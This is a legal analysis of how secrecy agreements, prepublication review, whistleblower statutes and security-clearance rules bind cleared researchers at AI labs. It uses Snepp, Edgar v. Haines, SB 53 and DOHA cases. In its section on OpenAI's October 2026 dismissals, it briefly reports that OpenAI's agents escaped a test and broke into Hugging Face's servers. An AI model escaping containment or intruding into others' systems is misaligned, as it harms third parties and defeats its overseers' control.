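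Courts rarely let the government block a publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A year later, in *United States v. Marchetti*, the Fourth Circuit treated Marchetti differently from the newspapers because he had learned the secrets in a position of trust and had signed an agreement to keep them.

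But the court let the agency withhold approval only for information that was classified and not already public. The agency had to act promptly, and the court thought 30 days should be the maximum. If an author objected to a cut, it was up to him to challenge it in court.

The court limited judges to deciding whether the information was classified and whether someone had already disclosed it publicly. They could not consider whether it deserved to be classified. The court reasoned that an item that looks trivial to a judge might matter to someone who knows the wider picture. Judge Craven agreed with the result but objected to this limit. He would have let an author try to prove that a classification was arbitrary, even if the author had to meet a high standard of proof.

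### Snepp v. United States

Frank Snepp, who served with the CIA in Vietnam, signed an agreement in 1968 not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published *Decent Interval*, a book about CIA activities in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. The trial court found that he had misled officials into thinking he would submit it. He had received about $60,000 in advances by the time the government sued.

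For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information, so the appeals court refused to take Snepp's earnings. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), with three of the nine justices dissenting. The majority held that Snepp had breached the trust placed in him by skipping the review, whether or not the book revealed a secret.

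The Court put the proceeds in a constructive trust, which treats the money as if Snepp had been holding it for the government. It also left in place an order requiring him to submit his future writing for review.

The majority gave two main reasons. An author may not know which details are harmful, because the CIA has a broader view of what might expose a source, and foreign sources need to believe that the agency can keep secrets. Admiral Stansfield Turner, then the CIA director, had testified that some sources had stopped working with the agency because of Snepp's book and others like it.

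Justice Stevens, writing for the dissenters, replied that the agreement existed to protect classified information and that Snepp had not revealed any. He argued that no statute, contract term or earlier court decision authorized the government to take Snepp's profits, and he objected that the Court had decided a new question without full argument. The majority answered that other remedies would not work, because nominal damages would deter no one and a jury trial for larger damages might force the CIA to reveal more secrets in court.

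The SF 312's forfeiture clause applies to money from disclosing classified information, but under *Snepp* an author can lose everything earned from a book that contains none. This penalty is less of a threat to most AI researchers, because the Court limited it to money that comes from the breach, and a research paper or blog post usually earns nothing. A researcher would have more to fear from a court order covering future work, the loss of her clearance or, if she revealed classified information, prosecution.

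### Edgar v. Haines

In April 2019, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on behalf of Edgar, Immerman, Goodman, Bhagwati and Fallon. They asked the courts to strike down the entire review systems of the CIA, the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department, and did not challenge the cuts to any particular book. Two of the officials they sued, Paul Nakasone and David Cohen, are now former officials who must follow such rules themselves.

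The trial court dismissed the case in 2020, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in June 2021. The judges accepted that the rules could reasonably discourage people from writing. But they held that the plaintiffs had given up most of their objection by signing the agreements, and that the systems were a reasonable way to protect secrets.

The plaintiffs argued that the rules cover almost anything a former official might write about the government. The court compared the process to a funnel, in which the agencies read a lot to remove a little. If the rules covered only texts containing secrets, authors would have to decide for themselves what was secret, which is the problem review is meant to solve. This is a good argument for making authors submit so much, but it is weaker for those who write about fast-moving events, because a text approved without cuts may still come back too late.

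The plaintiffs also wanted to limit the duty to people who had seen SCI. The court replied that someone with lower access, or even no clearance, can learn something at an agency that would reveal a secret if published.

Their third complaint was that reviewers could remove facts that were already public or that the author had learned after leaving. The government has a strong case here. Readers may treat a journalist's claim that an agency can break a certain cipher as a guess, but a former codebreaker who repeats it seems to confirm it. But the court also approved standards that protect some unclassified information, whereas *Marchetti* had allowed the CIA to hold back only classified material.

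The court was least convincing on delay. When the plaintiffs pointed out that the agencies have no binding deadlines, the court answered that the agencies have targets and that a few slow book reviews do not make the whole system unconstitutional. It declined to decide whether those reviews had taken too long, though Goodman's had lasted about eleven times the maximum that the same court suggested in 1972. An author who faces a long delay could still sue, but the debate she wanted to join might be over before she won.

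In the ACLU's *Reply to Brief in Opposition* (2022), the plaintiffs told the Supreme Court that *Snepp* had approved only the requirement to submit work for review, not every system an agency might build around it. This reading is fair because Snepp never went through the process, so the Court had no reason to examine how it worked. The Court declined to hear the case on May 23, 2022, leaving the Fourth Circuit's decision in place.

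### Disputes in 2026

No ruling or law from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed these rules, but complaints about them continue. *CIA Demands Navy Vet Delete Entire Manuscript for Book Detailing of CNN* (Fondacaro, 2026) reported that the CIA had told Zachary Young, a Navy veteran, to delete a whole book about his defamation case against CNN. Fondacaro's follow-up later in July, *CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book*, described the agency's letters to Young as contradictory. Both articles should be read with some caution because they appeared on NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticizes news outlets such as CNN. If they are accurate, the CIA went well beyond its usual practice, which it describes as finding the problem passages and helping the author write around them.

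Curlee (2026) made a broader criticism in *The Censorship Machine*, an August article for the national security site Lawfare, arguing that public retaliation and personal incentives have taught current and former officials to keep quiet. Statistics on redactions or delays would not capture this silence, because people who decide not to write submit nothing. Some of the *Edgar* plaintiffs described the same effect. Fallon turned down offers to write opinion pieces, and Edgar dropped some articles and wrote others differently.

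### A former NSA mathematician at a lab

Suppose a mathematician spends ten years at the NSA and then joins an AI lab. She signed the SF 312, the SCI form and the NSA's agreement. Her access has ended, and her new job involves no classified work. In her first year she drafts a paper on using AI to break codes, helps write a safety report on a new model, and writes a social media post about a news story on the NSA.

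The code-breaking paper should go to the NSA, even if she did all the experiments at the lab with public data. The 2021 policy requires affiliates to submit "official NSA/CSS information", which means information that the agency holds and that she obtained or produced through her service there. She could argue that a new result from a private lab does not qualify.

But the policy also lists what needs no review: information that is not about the NSA, the Defense Department or the intelligence community, information not obtained through the author's association with the NSA, and information not related to the author's work there. It is unclear whether a text must meet all three conditions or just one. Code-breaking is closely related to her work at the agency, so her paper is not exempt if all three are required.

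The SCI form strengthens the case for submitting. She may have chosen which cipher to attack, or skipped a promising approach, because of something she learned in a classified project. She might not notice this, and in *Snepp* the Supreme Court did not trust former officers to make that judgment alone. Her duty comes from these agreements, so it would exist even if the NSA had no plans to get a first look at labs' cryptographic findings.

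If her coauthors have never worked with the government, they have no duty to submit anything, but they cannot publish her sections until she gets approval. The NSA accepts only the final version, so the whole team may have to wait. The lab may also object to sending an unpublished result to a federal agency.

**The safety report** probably needs no review if she tested, for example, whether the model deceives its users. The NSA exempts material that contains nothing about the agency or the wider intelligence community and nothing that the author learned through her work there. But a chapter on whether the model can attack encryption would raise the same problem as the paper. If a colleague asks her to comment on a draft about the NSA, she must notify the agency, which treats her comments as a proposed publication. She needs the colleague's permission before she sends the agency any of the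 unpublished text that requires review.

**The social media post** needs review if it uses anything she knows from the NSA, because the agency's list of covered material includes internet postings and sets no minimum length. A post congratulating a colleague on a prize is exempt, but one saying that a newspaper described the NSA's methods correctly needs review and could also confirm a secret. Review may take five or six weeks, so in practice she can't comment on that day's news.

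She may want to show the paper to her manager, who has no clearance, before she sends it to the NSA. The CIA's rules would clearly forbid this. According to its review page, the CIA must give approval before an author shows covered material to a coauthor, editor, assistant or family member, and a CIA regulation defines publishing a personal work as communicating information "to one or more persons".

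The NSA's position is a little less strict. In 2013, an NSA web page defined public disclosure as disclosure to even one person without the necessary clearance or need to know. The NSA's 2021 policy defines it as disclosure to someone who has no government need for the information, when the agency cannot reasonably expect to stop the information from spreading further. Her manager has no such need, and any confidentiality agreement he signed with the lab gives the NSA no control over him. So if the draft contains government information, showing it to him probably already counts as public release, and she needed approval first.

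Her position is worse if the draft contains classified information, because she has then made an unauthorized disclosure and broken the SF 312, even if the manager deletes the file and tells no one. A clearance would not change this unless the manager also had a need to know.

If the draft contains no government information, showing it to her manager breaks no rule. But the review is supposed to establish that, and she cannot be sure beforehand. The cautious course is to tell him only that she is working on a paper about AI and cryptography, and to let him read it once the NSA has approved it. That is hard at a lab where people write in shared documents, because her colleagues could read the draft as she types.

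## When duties to the government and to the employer conflict

A lab would normally expect to see a draft by one of its mathematicians, because it pays her salary and owns the research, but her earlier promise to the NSA takes precedence. Duties to the government override duties to the employer when the law requires a report or when the information is classified. An employee who volunteers information about the lab to the government, however, has much weaker protection.

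### What an employee owes the company

Employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty under judge-made common law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 American Law Institute summary that courts often follow, describes this duty as acting for the employer's benefit in everything connected with the job. An employee may not secretly work for a competitor, or use the employer's confidential information for her own purposes or someone else's. Most of this duty ends when she leaves, but she must still keep the employer's confidences.

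The Restatement also limits what an employee owes her employer. She may tell the authorities that her employer is committing a crime or is about to. She must normally pass on facts that her employer would want to know, but she need not if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else.

Confidentiality agreements are usually stricter. A typical one covers anything nonpublic that the employee learns at work, valuable or not, and forbids her to share it outside the company without permission. If she breaches it, the company can sue her or fire her. In California, as in most states, an employer can dismiss someone for any lawful reason without proving misconduct, unless a contract provides otherwise.

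Trade secret law adds penalties. Under the federal statute, almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. At an AI lab, this includes model weights and training methods, and probably many unpublished test results. The owner can sue someone who discloses a secret in breach of a duty to protect it. If the person acted willfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice the ordinary damages.

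The criminal offenses are narrower. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section, a person who steals a trade secret knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison. Ordinary theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years, but prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. A researcher who sends a worrying test result to a federal agency would not easily fit that description.

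### Reports the law requires

A contract cannot forbid a report that the law requires, because courts do not enforce promises to break the law. The NISPOM rule also requires cleared companies to collect their employees' reports and forward many of them, so a lab that told cleared staff not to report their foreign contacts would endanger its own facility clearance.

Most required reports initially stay inside the company, because the employee gives them to the FSO, who also works there. The company then decides what the rule requires it to forward. Even if the employee uses a government channel, the company would struggle to argue that a required report misappropriates trade secrets. The statute applies that term to disclosure "without express or implied consent", and a company that takes on classified work has arguably consented to the reports that work requires.

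The reporting requirement excuses an employee for disclosing her employer's confidential information only if the report calls for that information. A researcher who meets a German company in Vienna has to name the company in her travel report and give the reason for the meeting, even if her lab has promised the company secrecy. "Discussing a possible partnership" should be enough of a reason. If she also attaches the lab's negotiating plan, the travel rule does not excuse that disclosure.

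An employee who makes a required report may have less explicit protection against retaliation than a whistleblower. The federal whistleblower laws protect disclosures about misconduct or danger, and a report that she shares a flat with a French citizen is about neither. If the lab fired her for making it, she would probably have to rely on state law. California courts let employees sue an employer that dismisses them for obeying the law or for refusing to break it. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's Supreme Court accepted that federal regulations can support such a claim. The NISPOM rule is a federal regulation, so her case would at least be arguable.

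### Classified information the company would want

The conflict is harder on the company when the employee knows something the company badly needs to know. An engineer might learn in a classified briefing that a foreign intelligence service has copied the lab's newest model. Her manager runs the team that could limit the damage, but she is not allowed to tell him because he has no clearance.

Her promise in the SF 312 applies even though the secret concerns the lab's own property. The government may have classified the report to protect the spy who supplied it, and a leak would endanger that person even if it came from a well-meaning manager.

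A cleared employee also cannot share classified information with someone just because that person is senior. If the board has excluded the chief executive from classified information by resolution, telling him would also break the board's assurance to the government. A director who once ran an intelligence agency may still have eligibility, but he must also have access and a need to know. Even then, he cannot repeat what he hears to the rest of the board. The directors may therefore make decisions about the company's security without knowing the most important fact.

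The engineer cannot get around the rule by hinting. If she urges her manager to replace every password tonight and refuses to explain, he may well guess the reason.

She can take the matter to the FSO or the senior management official. Both are cleared, but she can give them the details only if they have the required access and a need to know. Sometimes they can order a security measure that the company has good unclassified reasons to take anyway. She can also ask the agency that holds the information to brief an executive or write an unclassified warning. The agency may refuse, perhaps because it prefers to keep watching the thieves.

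A cleared employee who keeps classified information from her manager does not breach her duty of loyalty to the company, because that duty gives way to her superior duty to the government. Her clearance still does not excuse her from telling him unclassified facts about her work, such as a missed deadline or an ordinary software bug. If he orders her to reveal classified information, she must refuse, and she could probably sue if the lab fired her for refusing.

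### Reports the employee volunteers

SEAD 3's list of reportable matters does not include a lab misleading its customers or releasing a dangerous model. An employee who tells the government about such conduct is a whistleblower. Required reports cover matters on the list, often accuse nobody, and normally go through the company, while a whistleblower chooses to accuse someone, often the company itself, and may have good reason to avoid the FSO. Her protection depends on what she reports and whom she tells.

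A cleared executive who hides a failed test from the Defense Department may be committing fraud, which cleared colleagues would have to report. If the executive has no clearance, a researcher who knows about the test has to decide for herself whether to report it.

#### The trade secret immunity

In 2016 Congress added 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which protects some people who reveal trade secrets to the authorities. According to the text WIPO reprints, the person must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The person can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Neither the company nor prosecutors can use federal or state trade secret law against the person for such disclosures.

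The requirement of a suspected violation matters in AI safety because a dangerous release may be legal. Suppose a researcher believes that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, but knows of no law that prevents the lab from releasing it. She can describe her fears to a federal agency in general terms, but if she hands over the training method to support them, this immunity does not cover her, even if she is sincere.

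The protection also doesn't cover disclosures to a journalist or a private research group. Because it applies only to trade secret law, it doesn't by itself stop the lab from firing the employee or suing her for breach of contract, although a court might refuse to enforce the contract against someone who reported a crime. It doesn't excuse unlawful access either, so an employee who breaks into a colleague's account to find evidence can still face charges for the break-in.

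Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements made or updated since May 2016, or refer to a company policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that does neither cannot collect the extra damages or its attorney's fees from an employee who got no notice, but it can still sue for its actual losses.

#### Secrecy clauses in employment contracts

Defense contractors also face limits on their secrecy agreements with employees. The Defense Department's purchasing rules (DFARS, *Scope of subpart*) describe a 2021 law that bars the department from awarding a contract to a company whose agreements prohibit or restrict employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse on a defense contract to the department's authorized investigators. A clause that forbids all outside disclosures could trigger the bar, since it makes no exception for investigators.

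This threatens the company's business but does not directly cancel the clause. It also covers only reports about defense contracts to investigators within the department. It would not apply to a clause that stopped an employee from telling another agency about a safety problem in a consumer chatbot.

Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, the main whistleblower law for defense contractors, no "agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment" can waive the rights the law gives employees. A lab therefore cannot use a signed confidentiality agreement to defend a reprisal that the law forbids.

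### Channels for cleared contractor staff

Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, an employee of a defense contractor can take a complaint to several recipients, including a member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, a Defense Department employee who oversees the contract, and an authorized law enforcement official. Inspectors general are independent officials who investigate misconduct in federal agencies and their contracts. The employee can also go to someone inside the company whose job is to investigate misconduct.

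The law protects her if she reasonably believes that her information is evidence of any of the following:

- Gross mismanagement or waste, or an abuse of authority, connected with a defense contract
- A violation of law, rule or regulation related to such a contract
- A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The employee's belief must be reasonable, but it need not be correct. The item on public danger, unlike the others, does not mention a contract. Read literally, it could protect a safety researcher, with or without a clearance, who warns an inspector general about a lab's commercial model, as long as the lab is a defense contractor.

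If the lab punishes her, she has three years to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to describe a violation or has already been heard elsewhere. The investigation can take up to 180 days, or up to 180 more if she agrees to an extension. The department then has 30 days to decide. It can order the lab to give her job back, pay her lost wages and cover her legal costs. If the department refuses, or if it has not acted within 210 days of her complaint and she has not agreed to an extension, she can sue the lab in federal court and ask for a jury.

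A lab's reprisal against an employee is illegal even if a Defense Department official asked for it, unless the official had the authority to order it and the order left the lab no discretion.

#### The gap for intelligence work

This law does not apply to intelligence agencies. It also does not protect employees of an intelligence agency's contractor if their disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activities or if they discovered the matter while doing work for one. At a lab that worked for both the Army and the NSA, an engineer's protection could depend on which contract she was working on when she noticed the problem. Many people with SCI access would lack this protection, although they may see the most sensitive uses of AI.

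Contractors for most civilian agencies come under a parallel law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information*, but it does not close the gap. *Scope of subpart*, in the general federal purchasing rules (FAR), repeats the exclusion for intelligence work almost word for word. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the law also gives employees no new right to disclose classified information.

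Staff on intelligence contracts have a separate route under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. They can bring an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Despite its name, the act only set out a process for complaints, without protecting the people who make them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2018).

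Protection against reprisal came later, in 50 U.S.C. 3234. The section's definition of "contractor employee" includes people who work for subcontractors and grantees (U.S. Code 2019). By May 2026 the section also forbade agency officials to threaten agency employees with reprisal. But it leaves enforcement to the President, and a contractor's employee who loses her job appears to have no right to a jury trial comparable to the one that employees of other defense contractors have. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service recorded disagreement over whether intelligence contractors' staff had enough protection. The lack of an independent court remedy is a good reason to think they do not.

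Whichever law applies, a whistleblower with classified evidence must choose a recipient who is authorized to see it. Inspectors general and the intelligence committees have cleared staff and secure ways to receive documents. An ordinary congressional office may have neither, so an employee who emails a classified report to one could break her secrecy agreement while trying to use a lawful channel.

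#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers, including the leading labs, that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not punish certain employees for warning about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or about a breach of the act, or use a contract to prevent such warnings. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

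This covers some disclosures that the trade secret immunity does not, because the danger does not have to be illegal. But a risk is catastrophic under the law only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The special protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations of law.

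SB 53 is less useful for classified work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so a researcher who objects to a lawful military use of a model may not qualify for its protection. State law also cannot authorize her to give classified evidence to the state attorney general. She would have to take the evidence to a federal official who is allowed to see it.

The table compares the four laws.

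| Law | Whom it protects | Outside recipients | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Staff of defense and NASA contractors | Inspectors general, Congress, GAO, contract officials, law enforcement, courts | Intelligence work |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Staff of most civilian agencies' contractors | Much the same list | Intelligence work |
| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Staff of intelligence agencies and their contractors | Inspectors general, intelligence officials and committees | Enforcement left to the President |
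| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks at frontier developers | California's attorney general, federal authorities | Lawful federal activity |

None of the four lists includes journalists or private safety organizations, and AI safety researchers work with the latter all the time.

### OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. Its spokesperson said they had gone outside company procedures in a way that broke "the trust essential to our work", according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the three were safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization. Neither side's account suggests that they held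 clearances or had reported anything to the government.

A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied wrongdoing and described three rather different cases:

- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies during the investigation, and Korbak made every effort to follow them.
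- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models possible to monitor. The letter says that he coordinated with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

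Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote: "Talking to METR was my job." All three denied leaking information for a September article about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI rejected that account, saying on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, Forlini reported, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

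Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct favorably. The policies in force at the time and the messages to METR might settle much of the dispute, but neither side has published them.

Even on the researchers' account, whistleblower law would have given Korbak little protection. METR is a private organization, so a disclosure to it does not count as a report to an official under the trade secret immunity or any of the four laws above. His defense is that his job allowed the disclosure, which depends on what the company permitted. Balesni's conversations with superiors are closer to what the law protects, since SB 53 covers internal warnings. He would have to show that he had warned of a danger the act covers and that the warning contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies.

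OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Riley notes that Aschenbrenner later attributed his dismissal to sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

The case also shows how fast an employer can act. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out after a meeting. If a lab that is a defense contractor removed an employee the same way for talking to an inspector general, she might wait seven months before she could file a lawsuit. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Explicit rules would also help staff with clearances, because employees who do not know what the company allows may avoid even the channels that the law protects.

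### What an employee risks on each side

The government can impose heavier penalties than the employer can. An employee who gives classified information to someone not entitled to it can face up to 10 years in prison for each offense under the Espionage Act. Failing to make a required report is less serious, but she can lose her clearance for it. If the lab has plenty of commercial work, she may keep her job without a clearance, though a specialist in classified deployments probably would not.

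The company's penalties are milder, but it can impose them with much less proof. It can fire her within a day, and she may lose unvested shares worth more than her salary. A trade secret lawsuit is less likely if she spoke only to the government, partly because the company would have to explain in court what she had reported. If she spoke to a journalist or a rival company, her employer has a much better case and less reason not to sue.

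When the law clearly requires a report, the safer course is to make it and include only what the law requires. Whether to report voluntarily is harder to judge. An employee usually has no duty to the government to report a lab's misconduct, and if she does report it, she may lose her job and spend years trying to get it back. Legal protections reduce that risk, but she still has more incentive to stay silent.

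Most cleared staff probably face such conflicts rarely, because the lab and the government both want secrets kept. Neither wants a foreign intelligence service to steal model weights, and an employee who reports a suspicious stranger at a conference helps both. When OpenAI found a recorder in its conference room, it went to the FBI.

But the lab and the government also have secrets that they want to keep from each other. A lab may not want the Defense Department to learn of a failed test while they are negotiating a contract, and the department may not want the lab to learn what a model did in an operation. An employee who knows either secret cannot satisfy both sides by staying quiet. She may need a lawyer, and the trade secret immunity lets her show a lawyer the lab's secrets to report a suspected violation of law. She can show the government's secrets only to a lawyer whom the government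 has cleared and authorized to see them.

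## Losing a clearance, and its use as pressure

A cleared employee who hides something from the government can lose her clearance, and with it any job that requires one. The government can also use its power over clearances against an employer. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at a cybersecurity company because of one of its executives.

### From a missed report to a hearing

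Suppose the researcher who flew to Vienna for a conference forgot to tell her FSO about the trip. The mistake is easiest to fix before anyone asks about it. ClearanceJobs advises that people can often correct a forgotten travel report, but that knowingly leaving the trip unreported can turn a simple mistake into a serious security concern.

If someone else discovers the trip first, the lab may have to report her, and the government can open an inquiry. Investigators may interview her or send written questions. The Defense Department's regulation, which CustomsMobile reprints, also allows a psychiatric consultant to evaluate her medically. The government doesn't have to prove anything before it suspends her eligibility, which stops her classified work while it decides.

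If the government still has doubts, a contractor's employee goes through a process that dates from a 1960 executive order:

1. The government sends her a statement of reasons, which must be as detailed as national security permits.
2. She answers in writing. Either she or the government's lawyer can request a hearing.
3. An administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hears the case. The government must support any facts she disputes with "substantial evidence", which is less than proof that they are more likely true than not. She then has to persuade the judge that keeping her clearance is clearly consistent with national security.
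4. The losing side can go to DOHA's Appeal Board. The Board does not retry the case, but checks whether the evidence supports the judge's findings and whether the decision was arbitrary or contrary to law.

A ruling in the applicant's favor may not be final. In April 2026, the Appeal Board of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals sent back a January decision granting someone eligibility. It told the judge to set out explicitly the nature of the foreign government involved, including its history of intelligence gathering.

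The time this takes varies widely. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01240* (Harvey, 2026), less than five months passed between the statement of reasons and the denial. In *ISCR Case No. 23-01531* (Katauskas, 2026), decided a day later, it took almost three years, partly because a government shutdown furloughed all the judges for six weeks. Both men were applying for work as linguists. An engineer whose eligibility is suspended for that long could miss several generations of a lab's models.

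### How SEAD 4 weighs concealment

Adjudicators and judges apply the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4. Its 13 guidelines cover subjects such as foreign influence, debt and alcohol. Each lists facts that could disqualify someone and facts that could reduce the concern. The adjudicator is supposed to weigh the whole person, but must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

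An unreported foreign relationship can count against an employee under two guidelines. Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers relationships that create a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation, and lists failure to report a foreign association as a separate concern. Guideline E, on personal conduct, covers dishonesty and unwillingness to follow rules, and applies even if the foreign friend is harmless.

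Under the guidelines, coming forward early counts in an employee's favor. Under Guideline B, it helps if she promptly followed the reporting rules. Under Guideline E, it helps if she made a good-faith effort to correct an omission "before being confronted with the facts". Bad advice from a lawyer or security officer can also excuse an omission, if she cooperated fully once she learned of the requirement. An adjudicator who finds a problem too minor for revocation can recommend a warning.

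Guideline E also lists releasing proprietary information and breaking a written commitment to an employer as concerns. A cleared researcher who shares a lab's unpublished test results with an outside safety group could therefore lose her clearance as well as her job, even if none of the material was classified. A report of adverse information from the lab to DCSA could be enough to start the process, without a lawsuit.

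### Decisions on unreported travel and contacts

In *ISCR Case No. 20-01445*, Noel (2024) ruled on an engineer at a federal contractor who traveled to Colombia in August 2017 and February 2018 without telling his FSO. His employer filed an incident report in March 2018, after he failed to return to work on time. A counterintelligence officer interviewed him the same day, and he admitted both trips and his engagement to a Colombian woman.

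He then made things worse by telling a background investigator that he had met her in a shopping mall. They had met on a dating site, and he was embarrassed about it. In a second interview he denied meeting her online, and changed his answer only after repeated questions. He also claimed not to know the travel rules. He had signed a record of his security training, but testified that he had not read the materials.

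He had divorced by the time of the decision, and Noel resolved the foreign influence concern in his favor. She wrote that the country was "not of particular importance" because his own conduct had created the risk. He lost under Guideline E because he had lied. The case lasted almost six years from the incident report, and he kept working for most of that time, until his employer put him on leave in February 2023.

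The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 23-00544* (2024), the Appeal Board decision mentioned earlier, concerns a contractor who resumed a relationship with a Chinese citizen he suspected of spying. In 2018 he had reported about 40 warning signs to the FBI, including her attempt to recruit him to work as a software engineer for China. He had broken off the relationship that December and moved to another state.

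She contacted him again in April 2019 and said she wanted to have his child. He flew to see her without informing the FBI or his new FSO, and she became pregnant. He reported it when she moved in with him in May, but left out his earlier suspicions. In August, two months after their wedding, he told the FSO that he thought she was a spy. FBI agents barred him from his workspace. His employer soon fired him, and he was out of work for a year.

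At his hearing, the facility security officer at his next employer recommended him for a clearance. He had told that employer his whole history and was following a plan to manage the risk. The judge called him "an upstanding and loyal American" but ruled against him, partly because his former wife could use their son as leverage. The Appeal Board upheld the ruling in September 2024.

The decision is harsh on someone who had reported so much, but his silence in April 2019 did him serious harm. The judge thought that if he had called the FBI agents then, he might have learned that the woman was facing deportation and probably wanted a child so she could stay in the country. A colleague who heard about the decision might wrongly conclude that silence is safer.

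In a third case, *ISCR Case No. 24-00213*, Hale (2025) found that an information security analyst had renewed his Nigerian passport and used it for several trips home after stating that he had renounced his Nigerian citizenship. The analyst told an investigator that he had not used the passport since becoming an American. Hale accepted that the analyst's ties to Nigeria were no longer a problem but denied him a clearance because of his answers.

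Honesty does not guarantee eligibility either. Harvey (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 23-00935*, denied eligibility to a logistics specialist who had listed two women in Niger and Belize on his questionnaire and told an investigator about his affairs with them. He had sent both women money for years. People can still be found eligible after making mistakes, however. Ross (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 24-02477*, granted eligibility in June to someone who had broken rules on handling protected information.

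These published decisions leave out people whose problems ended with a warning or a late report, so they make the system look stricter than most cleared staff will find it. They do show that lying about a foreign contact can be more damaging than the contact itself.

### When a false answer becomes a crime

Forgetting to report a holiday is not in itself a crime, but lying about it to an investigator can be. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a person who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a federal matter can face up to five years in prison. HonestMOS's *Security Clearance Adjudicative Guidelines*, a guide for service members, warns that the law covers answers on the SF 86 questionnaire.

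An honest mistake does not meet that test, and prosecutors have to prove the lie beyond a reasonable doubt. The government needs much less to revoke a clearance. In the Colombia case, Noel found that the engineer had lied deliberately, but her decision mentions no criminal charge.

### Why courts rarely intervene

An employee who loses at the Appeal Board will rarely get a court to reconsider whether she deserves a clearance. The main reason is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, then dismissed him because his job required one. He wanted the board that hears federal employees' appeals to examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

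The Court ruled that the board had no power to do so. It held that the President, as Commander in Chief, controls access to national security information, and that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". A clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, and the Court thought outsiders were poorly placed to second-guess it. The Court added that such decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials", the passage that Harvey quoted in the Niger and Belize case.

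The ruling has limits. Congress can still provide for outside review, and judges still hear some claims that do not require them to decide whether a person is trustworthy. The FBI official Wilfred Rattigan brought one such claim over false reports by colleagues. Judges have also considered whether a revocation violated the Constitution. In December 2025, a federal trial judge in Washington barred the government from enforcing a presidential memorandum that had stripped the whistleblower lawyer Mark Zaid of his clearance. The judge left agencies free to act against Zaid through their normal procedures. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so an engineer at an AI lab could not count on the same result.

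### Protection against retaliation

Under 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), agency officials may not revoke or deny a clearance because someone lawfully disclosed wrongdoing, for example to an inspector general. Since 2018 the law has also covered employees of contractors and subcontractors. Congress left disputes over this ban to the executive branch rather than the courts. An employee who suspects retaliation first appeals within the agency, and can then appeal to the Director of National Intelligence under procedures in a further directive, SEAD 9.

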